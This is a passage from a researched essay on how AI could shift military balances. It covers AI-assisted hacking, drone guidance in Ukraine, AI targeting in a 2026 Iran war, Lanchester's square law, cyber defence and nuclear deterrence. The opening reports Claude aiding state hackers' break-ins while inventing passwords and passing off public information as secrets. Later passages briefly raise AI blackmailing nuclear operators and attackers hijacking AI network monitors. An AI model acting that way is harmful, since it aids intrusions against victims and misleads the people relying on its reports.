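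Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had found, so the hackers had to check its work. This account comes from Anthropic, Claude's developer, and outsiders can't see the records behind it. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that hackers had used its model, except perhaps a reputation for catching them.

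The Chinese group depended on an American company that could watch what it was doing and close its accounts. Such groups are becoming less dependent on companies like this. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed more than half the steps of a simulated network attack in the British and American tests described earlier. The congressional report also found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, most recently in August 2026, though what they discussed is unknown.

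In China's best-known hacking campaigns, which American officials call Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, hackers broke into telecommunications networks and other critical infrastructure without needing AI agents. China might be able to use this access to cause disruption during a war. In testimony to the US-China commission, Lin (2026) cited an American intelligence assessment that Beijing could consider aggressive cyberattacks on military assets and infrastructure if it thought a major conflict with the United States was imminent. AI could let the same number of hackers prepare many more of these break-ins.

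### Russia and the drone war in Ukraine

Drones have become the main killing weapon in Ukraine. By August 2025, Ukrainian drones accounted for about 80% of Russian casualties and 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles, according to an article in Foreign Affairs (2025). The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) puts Ukraine's production at four million drones a year. Most are small and short-range. Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with much larger one-way drones based on the Iranian Shahed. Iran supplied thousands of them, and Russia has since built tens of thousands more.

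Few of these drones need much AI. A pilot usually flies the small ones by radio, watching live video from the drone. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, and the pilot loses control in the last few hundred metres.

Terminal guidance by machine vision solves this problem. While the link still works, the pilot finds a target on the screen and marks it. The drone's computer stores what that part of the picture looks like and searches for the same pattern in each new frame. If the pattern drifts to the left, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting until it hits. None of this requires a radio signal, so jamming no longer helps the defender. But the computer can lose the target in smoke or behind trees, or when the target's appearance changes quickly.

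Many Ukrainian drones now have this ability, but a person has still chosen the target, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Some of Ukraine's long-range drones can also fly up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. These drones navigate autonomously, but people choose the destination beforehand.

A few weapons may already be fully autonomous. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out fully autonomous attacks on a small scale, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, though this is the manufacturer's own claim. Three years later, Scharre still describes drones that search a wide area and attack what they find, and swarms of thousands, as future developments.

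Ukraine is not an authoritarian state, and it developed much of this technology to defend itself against one. Russia has the same reasons to want it, because Ukraine jams Russian drones too, and both armies can study the drones they shoot down. Russia is also reorganising its forces around drones, and its navy began forming regiments of uncrewed systems in July 2026, according to ISW. China helps by providing 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* reports that figure from the US-China commission.

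Cheap drones have not given Russia an easy advantage. According to CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats and missiles, and it has learned to shoot down more than 90% of Russia's Shahed drones, partly with interceptor drones that can cost as little as $1,000.

### Iran and the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting stopped on April 8. Over those 39 days, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Scharre's essay *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026).

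There is good evidence of AI targeting only by US forces. They used language models inside the Maven Smart System, which collects intelligence from many sources on one screen, to rank targets and plan strikes. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was among the tools recommending targets. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle. The AI helped US forces redirect aircraft mid-flight as the situation changed, though they would have controlled the air without it.

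Iran's drones were useful mainly because they were cheap. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot missiles in the first 16 days of the war, at about $3.4 million each, according to CFR. That comes to roughly $5.8 billion. At the usual estimate of $35,000 apiece, the 4,400 drones Iran launched over the whole war would have cost about $154 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Patriots also had to stop ballistic missiles, which are much more expensive than drones. But the defenders were also running out of interceptors. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half its Patriots and 50 to 80% of its THAAD missiles, which cost even more.

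Iran did real damage, but its drones caused only part of it. Iranian missiles destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft, one of only 16 in the American fleet, and hit five refuelling planes. Seven American service members died. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still had tight control over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

Scharre concludes that drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries. Cheap drones use commercial parts that no country can keep from the others. AI models also spread quickly, partly through distillation, so he expects China's military to have, within months, models as good as those America used in Iran, and other armies and armed groups to follow. The advantage then depends on who adopts the technology best. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but had fallen behind Japan and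 the United States by the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre also cites political scientist Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart.

If Scharre is right, an authoritarian state would struggle to dominate the world through a lead in AI, because its lead would soon disappear. But weaker autocracies would find it easier to hold off a stronger democracy, as Iran did.

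The war supports his argument about drones better than his argument about AI. Iran survived with simple drones, missiles and a favourable position beside a narrow strait, none of which required a good language model. Biddle's average is also less reassuring than it looks, because countries that are far behind often avoid war or give in without fighting, and those cases are missing from the data. The drone advantage may not last. The United States already has interceptor drones that cost about $15,000, less than half the usual estimate for a Shahed, but it has to make enough of them.

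Scharre thinks the levelling is incomplete. Chips still limit how widely an army can use AI, so he wants the United States to keep restricting China's supply. He hopes these restrictions and a crackdown on distillation could extend a three-month American lead to 18 months, giving the armed forces time to learn what the technology is good for.

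## Could better AI defeat a major military power?

Nobody has yet described a convincing way for AI alone to defeat a country with a large modern army and the factories to resupply it. A big lead in AI would still help a great deal and might be enough against a weaker opponent. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on defence, told the US Senate that very advanced AI could upset the military balance in two ways (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). One is a "wonder weapon", a single new capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a decisive advantage. The other is a "systemic shift", in which AI changes the ordinary building blocks of military strength and the countries that adapt best gain the most.

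### Wonder weapons

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company with a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A government with that model might find so many security flaws in an enemy's networks that it could destroy the enemy's ability to launch cyberattacks in return.

Even if a cyberattack took out all of an enemy's hackers, the enemy would still have ships, aircraft and artillery, though probably with worse communications. To win the war outright, the attack would have to disable the weapons as well, and armed forces keep many critical systems off the internet. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that AI has no reliable way to cross such an "air gap". Spies can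 sometimes carry malicious code across on a USB stick, but they would have to do it at a great many sites at once. Weisiger adds that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberweapons. Human hackers carried out those attacks, however, and AI could still do much better.

The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon raises this objection to AI-guided strikes on nuclear forces, and it applies here too. A leader would have to risk the country on a plan that had worked only in simulation. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that a wonder weapon could lead to war even if it doesn't exist, because a government that believes its rival is about to get one may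 attack first.

AI might also produce a wonder weapon indirectly, by speeding up research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of new methods for finding submarines, decades beyond what the designers of today's submarines planned for. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and somebody would still have to build and deploy the sensors. But this route is hard to rule out, because if the weapon depends on science that nobody has done yet, the lack of a convincing example today is only weak evidence against it.

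### Numbers against quality

The systemic shift is easier to examine. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It recommends that the US military use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive enemies, delegate command and withstand cyberattacks. This would be a big change for armed forces that have spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive weapons.

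The argument for larger forces comes from equations Frederick Lanchester wrote during the First World War. According to the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was once twice as powerful, but machine guns and artillery made it four times as powerful.

To see why, suppose that A drones fight B drones. Each drone on the first side destroys enemies at rate a, and each on the second side at rate b. The two forces then shrink like this:

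dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant during the fight. The side that starts with the larger value will still have drones when the other has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because extra drones do more damage and also give the enemy more targets to destroy.

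By this law, 1,000 drones that are each four times as effective match 2,000 ordinary ones, since 4 × 1,000² = 2,000². A force outnumbered ten to one would need drones that are each a hundred times as effective.

According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the RAND study, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. The RAND researchers suspect that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can get against a sophisticated enemy. In a modern version with the same advantage, 300 autonomous jets would lose to 950 cheap drones, and about 300 of the drones would survive, according to the equation.

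The law also implies that, on a fixed budget, a drone that costs twice as much has to be four times as effective to be worth buying. RAND estimates that China's piloted J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The J-20 would then have to be about 22 times as effective to justify its price. Robotic aircraft are cheaper partly because they need no life support or ejection seat, and an air force can keep them in storage for years, like missiles.

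The square law puts a state with strong software but weak manufacturing at a disadvantage, because military strength rises in proportion to each drone's effectiveness but with the square of the number of drones. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an estimate from Ukraine that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That roughly fivefold gain is very impressive for a technology that one Ukrainian company sells for $300 per drone. Under the square law, though, it is worth only about 2.2 times as many drones, and a country with enough factories could match it by building more.

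The United States leads in AI, but China is much stronger in manufacturing. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, warns that America could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese parts, which don't yet exist. If so, China could be a formidable opponent without leading in AI, and if the two countries' AI were equally good, manufacturing capacity would decide the outcome. Amodei argued similarly in a 2025 essay, quoted by ChinAI, that China's industrial base could help it take a commanding lead even if its AI were only as good as America's. Jeffrey Ding replies that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. He may be right, but China could still build far more drones despite this inefficiency.

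The square law doesn't fit every kind of fighting, and some of the exceptions help the side with better software. Lanchester modeled units that keep firing until the enemy destroys them, but a one-way drone attacks only once. If 1,000 such drones each have a 75% chance of hitting a target, they hit about 750 targets, the same number as 5,000 drones with a 15% chance. Quality and quantity count equally here, so the fivefold gain in Ukraine would be worth five times as many drones.

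Defences can also magnify small advantages. If a defender can shoot down 900 drones in one wave, an attacker who sends 1,000 gets 100 through and one who sends 1,100 gets 200 through. The 10% increase in numbers doubles the damage, but a small improvement in the defender's software could cancel that gain. The square law also applies only if every drone can find and reach an enemy, which hills, smoke and jamming often prevent.

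The most important exception is an extreme gap in quality. If one side's weapons can't hurt the other side at all, having more of them doesn't help. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen facing Marines assumes a gap of nearly this size. RAND's ceiling of nine to one rules out such a gap, but the ceiling comes from wars that people planned, using weapons that people designed. The two camps probably disagree mainly about whether powerful AI could exceed it.

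### Hiding and finding

AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals much faster than human analysts can. The RAND researchers think it could still make the battlefield more confusing, because the side that is hiding can use AI too.

A "fog of war machine" is a program that plans military deception. The idea goes back to a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. Such a program might send out decoys, fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead, then let the enemy see a few real units to make the rest harder to interpret. It could also add signs of fakery to genuine signals so that the enemy never collects clean examples of them.

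According to ScienceBlog, the researchers also give a mathematical reason. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and companies do it well enough every day with approximate answers. The researchers' better argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

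Simple tricks have worked against AI so far. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable or plywood weapons as decoys, as well as cloaks that mask body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting the enemy's data. Newer models would presumably recognise a person hiding in a cardboard box, but the other side would then use AI to design its decoys.

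Better hiding mostly helps defenders, who can stay still and keep quiet. An attacker has to move, and moving makes noise, heat and radio traffic. This is a serious problem for a government bent on conquest, particularly if it has to send a fleet across open water.

### Central or local command

The RAND study favours "mission command", the existing practice in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. It doesn't expect a single AI to direct an entire war, or swarms to make every decision for themselves. This is because front-line units know things that headquarters doesn't, and headquarters knows things that they don't. Better AI at either level doesn't remove this difference.

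The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates the idea with an officer named Shevchenko, who uses Ukraine's DELTA combat system. AI flags a few heat signatures as a possible artillery position, and Shevchenko requests a strike without looking at the full video feeds. Meanwhile, analysts at headquarters keep studying the whole battlefield.

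Autocrats may find this way of working hard to accept. The PLA's leaders, who already distrust their officers' judgement, might use AI to keep more decisions at the top. If RAND is right, this would make the PLA fight worse, especially once jamming cut headquarters off from the front. But a ruler who does not trust his captains might trust an AI program that is installed with each unit, receives the same information as the unit and follows the ruler's instructions. That could shrink the advantage democracies hope to get from trusting their junior officers.

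### Cyber attack and defence

AI is now finding software flaws much faster than people can fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Among the AI-found flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

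For now, this backlog probably favours attackers. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix all of them and then get everyone to install the fixes. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number they exploit will double too.

How bad this is depends on the target. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world. Ding became less worried after reading how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested its software with Mythos, because many of Mozilla's systems turned out to be fairly well protected. But a browser maker has unusually good security engineers, so a water company or a hospital is likely to do worse.

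The state with the best model should find the most software flaws, but exploiting them against a rival is risky because both countries run much of the same software. Reporting a flaw leads to a repair that also protects the rival, while keeping it secret leaves the state's own banks and power stations vulnerable. An autocracy may find secrecy easier, since it can order companies to cooperate. Ding accepts that China's existing rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige Chinese AI companies to share a Mythos-like capability with the government first. But according to a study he cites, the rules are unclear about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be, and the responsible ministry probably couldn't cope with the volume of reports.

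RAND is more optimistic about the long run. If AI helps programmers write code with far fewer flaws, attackers will have fewer to exploit. But AI security tools are themselves a target, and an attacker who took over the AI monitoring a network could get into all of it. Old code also stays in use for years. So if a disabling cyber strike ever becomes possible, it will most likely be when AI has become very good at finding flaws and most of the old code is still running.

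### The limits of genius and speed

Weisiger's essay mainly argues that a superhuman general could achieve less than one might think. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes guess wrong. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble, though it looks like genius in hindsight. If the French and British had noticed sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army and surrounded it. AI might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but it could not have guaranteed success.

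Ground troops who gather in one place attract overwhelming fire, so defenders spread out, hide and give up territory slowly to gain time. AI could minimise the number of soldiers and the amount of equipment an attacker loses in breaking through such a defence, but the losses would still be large.

Unpredictability also protects a general only against moves the general has thought of, so it would not help against an AI that invented a new kind of weapon. Weisiger replies that the other side adapts, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jammers and nets against drones. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge there, partly because each quickly copied the other.

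In the war with Iran, the Maven targeting system could apparently supply targets many times faster than US aircraft and missiles could hit them, or than commanders wanted to. According to an official's account reported by Steckler, people had once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Yet US forces averaged only about 340 strikes a day. Steckler adds that the faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

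Weisiger argues that supply is the real limit on an AI-run army. Each side would prioritise destroying any machine that gave the other an advantage, so the army would need constant replacements and could fight only as fast as its factories and transport allowed. Much simpler AI also provides many of the benefits of speed, and a rival would probably have it by then.

Weisiger expects the gap to grow between armies that use AI well and armies that don't use it. An autocracy with excellent AI might therefore find it easier to defeat a poorly equipped neighbour, even if it could not defeat the United States or China. It would then have to govern the country it had defeated. The United States won its battles in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the governments it wanted. That comparison may be too reassuring, because an occupier willing to use surveillance like that in Xinjiang would have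 options that the Americans did not use.

### How quickly could an army adopt it?

Anthropic claims that a regime could field new AI capabilities, including autonomous targeting and swarm coordination, within weeks. Ding disputes this. Anthropic's evidence is the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing new equipment has shrunk to weeks.

Ding's research on electricity also suggests why armies change so slowly. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that much of a general-purpose technology's effect on an army comes indirectly, as the civilian economy becomes more productive and supplies the army with better products. An army therefore has to wait for industry, which can be slow to change. An IMF review of Ding's book (2024) notes that the electrical generator dates from 1871, but American industry did not electrify widely until decades later. One reason, according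 to Pruet and colleagues, is that factories at first simply replaced their old central engines with electric power. They think the world may be making the same mistake with AI.

Anthropic and Ding are partly talking about different things. Maven has been in development since 2017, and the Pentagon has connected it to data and trained people to use it. With that in place, a better model could make it five times faster. An army that has already spent years building the system that runs its software can probably install new software in weeks.

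New machines and new ways of fighting take longer. Steckler lists eight barriers in the US military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The US Army, for example, took from 2013 to 2025 to develop and settle on a new fitness test. Drones also have technical problems that no reform will fix quickly. The best object-recognition models perform about 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than they do in the laboratory.

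A war for survival would lower most of these barriers, but Steckler doubts that it would solve the industrial and technical problems in time. China could skip some of the politics and oversight even in peacetime. Skipping the tests might be a mistake, because soldiers are reluctant to rely on weapons they don't trust, and the PLA already has trouble with falsified maintenance records.

The best reply to Ding is that AI, unlike a generator, may help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects old systems, and it could help draft new training and tactics. The manager of one US Army AI project complained in 2024 that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and language models are now good at the tedious work of organising and labelling data. An improvement could also reach every drone in a fleet overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

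This would shorten the delay, but it is hard to say by how much. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares armed forces to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. AI could offer excellent advice on unwiring the jaw, but officials would still have to agree. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a state gains power from AI only where the AI does a specific job at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this will sometimes be unworkable.

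If AI gives one side a sudden advantage, that advantage will probably come first in hacking, intelligence and planning, which need little new equipment. Drone fleets and undersea sensors would take longer to produce, unless AI could also build and run the factories.

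## Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

Nuclear weapons would probably still protect a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal, though less certainly if AI improved faster than that state could adapt. A country could fall behind in drones, hacking and planning and still be able to destroy its enemy's cities. It would rely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

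A state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which strength and skill decide. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

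A government's nuclear threat is believable when its own survival is at stake, but less so when it is defending a minor territory or an ally. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and would have to hope that the United States would risk nuclear war to defend it. A state with much better AI might therefore conquer some of its neighbours even if every large nuclear arsenal remained secure.

To defeat a nuclear power outright, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons before they were launched, block the launch orders, or shoot down the missiles. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

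### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies depend mostly on sound, which the ocean distorts and other noise masks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects a state with a big AI lead to search the oceans with large fleets of radar and laser satellites, then send underwater drones to follow the submarines they find. The lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down, though Pimpale says this is within submarines' usual operating depths.

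Tracking the submarines continuously would be harder than detecting them briefly. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Covering even part of the ocean would take a huge number of them, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys, or keep its real submarines close to home. Fearon repeats a suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior.

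According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the US Navy trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were vulnerable because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could never destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

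The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than China or Russia does, and it has no mobile land-based missiles. If China learned to find submarines reliably, the United States would therefore lose more than China would if the United States learned to do the same.

### Missiles on land

The political scientists Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy well before today's AI. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, mainly because missiles had become more accurate.

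In a 2018 reply published by the American Physical Society, critics accepted the point about silos but thought it mattered little, because only the United States and Russia then kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. China has since built hundreds of silos, so the point now applies to it too, but better accuracy does not help an attacker hit weapons it can't find.

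Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and can train AI on pictures of launchers from military parades. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), Paul Bracken concluded that such technology was already giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile forces.

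In most unclassified studies, an attacker that has roughly located a truck-mounted launcher bombards the whole surrounding area with nuclear warheads. AI that narrows the search lets the attacker use fewer warheads. In open country, though, the area grows with the square of the distance the truck could have driven since it was last seen, so doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area. Faster trucks, netting and dummy launchers don't require good AI, so a country that is behind can still use them.

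### Missile defence

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defender has to detect the launch, track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and work out which are real warheads. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but it could not stop Russia's.

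AI could help a defender predict missile trajectories, recognise decoys and design lighter interceptors. But training AI to recognise decoys requires good data on them, and the enemy can hide its decoys or make its missile tests misleading. Adding decoys is also usually cheaper than adding interceptors.

Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon seems sceptical that AI could detect all such smuggling.

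### Command systems and the people who run them

An attacker might find it easier to stop the order to retaliate than to find every weapon. The American system for nuclear warning, command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and flying command posts. But some parts of such systems are very hard to destroy. China, Russia and the United States all have bunkers at least 700 metres underground, which could withstand a direct nuclear hit.

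Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks. AI might find ways to blind warning systems or delay orders, and even a short delay would give an attacker more time to hunt for launchers. The danger could grow as states replace analogue equipment with digital systems. But the attacker would need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and the victim could mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. Fearon recommends isolating the most important systems more strictly and using printed tables of random codes.

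Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the general staff did not respond. Experts disagree about whether the system was ever fully in service.

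Amodei worries that AI could also influence the people who operate nuclear weapons. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail them, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. If AI lacked such extreme powers, an attacker would have to win over many people without any of them reporting it. Submarine crews can be at sea for months, which would make them hard to reach.

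It may be easier to mislead operators than to win them over. In 1983, a Soviet warning system showed incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, fears that an officer who trusted AI too much would be less likely to question it. An attacker could presumably exploit the same trust to make a real attack look like a malfunction.

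### How likely is a perfect first strike?

Suppose a state has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance against each warhead rises to 99%, the chance of destroying them all is about 37%. The attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each warhead to be 99% sure of destroying them all.

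Real warheads are not independent, however, because they share submarines, software and communications. If the state puts 20 warheads on each of five submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, five warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If all 100 warheads depend on one command network, and the attacker has a 95% chance of permanently disabling it, that is also the chance of no retaliation, with a 5% chance of facing the whole arsenal. To avoid such shared failures, some states keep several kinds of weapon and several ways to order their use.

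Shared faults can hurt the attacker too. If its AI has learned to recognise launchers from misleading pictures, that one flaw could cause it to miss dozens of them.

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds, since it works best against a few missiles and a first strike might leave only a few. In the original example with independent warheads, a defence that stopped nine out of ten survivors would raise the chance that nothing got through from 0.6% to about 61%. That interception rate is optimistic, because the surviving missiles could carry decoys. But an attacker could use several methods at once, so judging each one separately would be a mistake.

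Experts also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Most academic theorists think a country that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still suffer unbearable retaliation from the rest. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some optimists go further than the academics and think even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. A leader who attacked with a 61% chance of escaping retaliation would face a 39% chance of losing at least one city.

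### Would a very large lead be enough?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks even extremely advanced AI could not find every hidden weapon. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's 2025 review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), describes two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, and the attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore, which it can't get from the same unreliable data. Second, combining data from many sensors is mathematically difficult, a problem the RAND study of future warfare also cited.

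Lin points out that this difficulty applies to the worst cases, and that approximate answers may often be good enough. Such answers are more useful in an ordinary battle than in a first strike, where an attacker with a nearly complete list of the enemy's submarines could still lose several cities. The defender can also test its decoys against its own weapons and sensors, while the attacker has to guess.

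Pimpale also thinks a large lead could be enough, but because AI could make the leader's interceptors cheaper than its rival's missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. But if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the cost advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by automating engineering and administration.

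Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold reduction look difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 or 22%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale thinks much of that cost is really engineering labour. Some satellite navigation devices, for example, cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He could be right, but factories, testing and launches would still take time.

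Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states can respond. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and might have years to react, but it might miss software that suddenly made much better use of data the attacker already had. The most dangerous advantage might therefore be a secret improvement in intelligence analysis, though Fearon's objection about untested plans would still apply.

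### Conquest without an invasion

Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to depend on nuclear deterrence, though he does not claim that AI will defeat it. He recommends making nuclear forces more secure but doubts that anyone can know in advance which defences would work against powerful AI.

Amodei also describes how a state might get around the deterrent by using surveillance and propaganda to take over another country, without creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. It could read officials' messages, blackmail a few ministers and use chatbots to shift public opinion. No government would start a nuclear war over any one of these, and by the time the pattern was obvious, the people who could order retaliation might already be under foreign influence. He adds that an attacker with a drone swarm might attack despite the nuclear threat, because it is unclear whether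 a democracy would use nuclear weapons against drones.

Winter-Levy says that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have had very mixed results against nuclear states, and Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to produce distrust and division than obedience. Powerful AI might be much more persuasive than anything seen so far. Even so, subversion would probably be slow, and the victim could fight it with counterintelligence, better security and expulsions long before it had to consider using nuclear weapons.

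### Could fear cause the war first?

Karl Mueller's warning about wonder weapons that don't exist also applies to nuclear deterrence, because a country might attack if it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that winning the race does not let a state rule the others if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that the others will take dangerous steps to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it.

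While the United States leads in AI, authoritarian China and Russia have more reason than America to fear for their nuclear arsenals. Pimpale notes that a lagging country would have to act early, because attacking datacentres would achieve little once the leader had trained a sufficiently capable AI. That gives it a reason to act before it has good evidence of the threat. The same fear underlies the option of deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

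A deliberate nuclear attack seems unlikely, though. Leaders know roughly what nuclear war would look like, but they can only guess how bad it would be to lose an AI race. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that fear can give a government a motive for war, but the government still has to decide that attacking would leave it better off.

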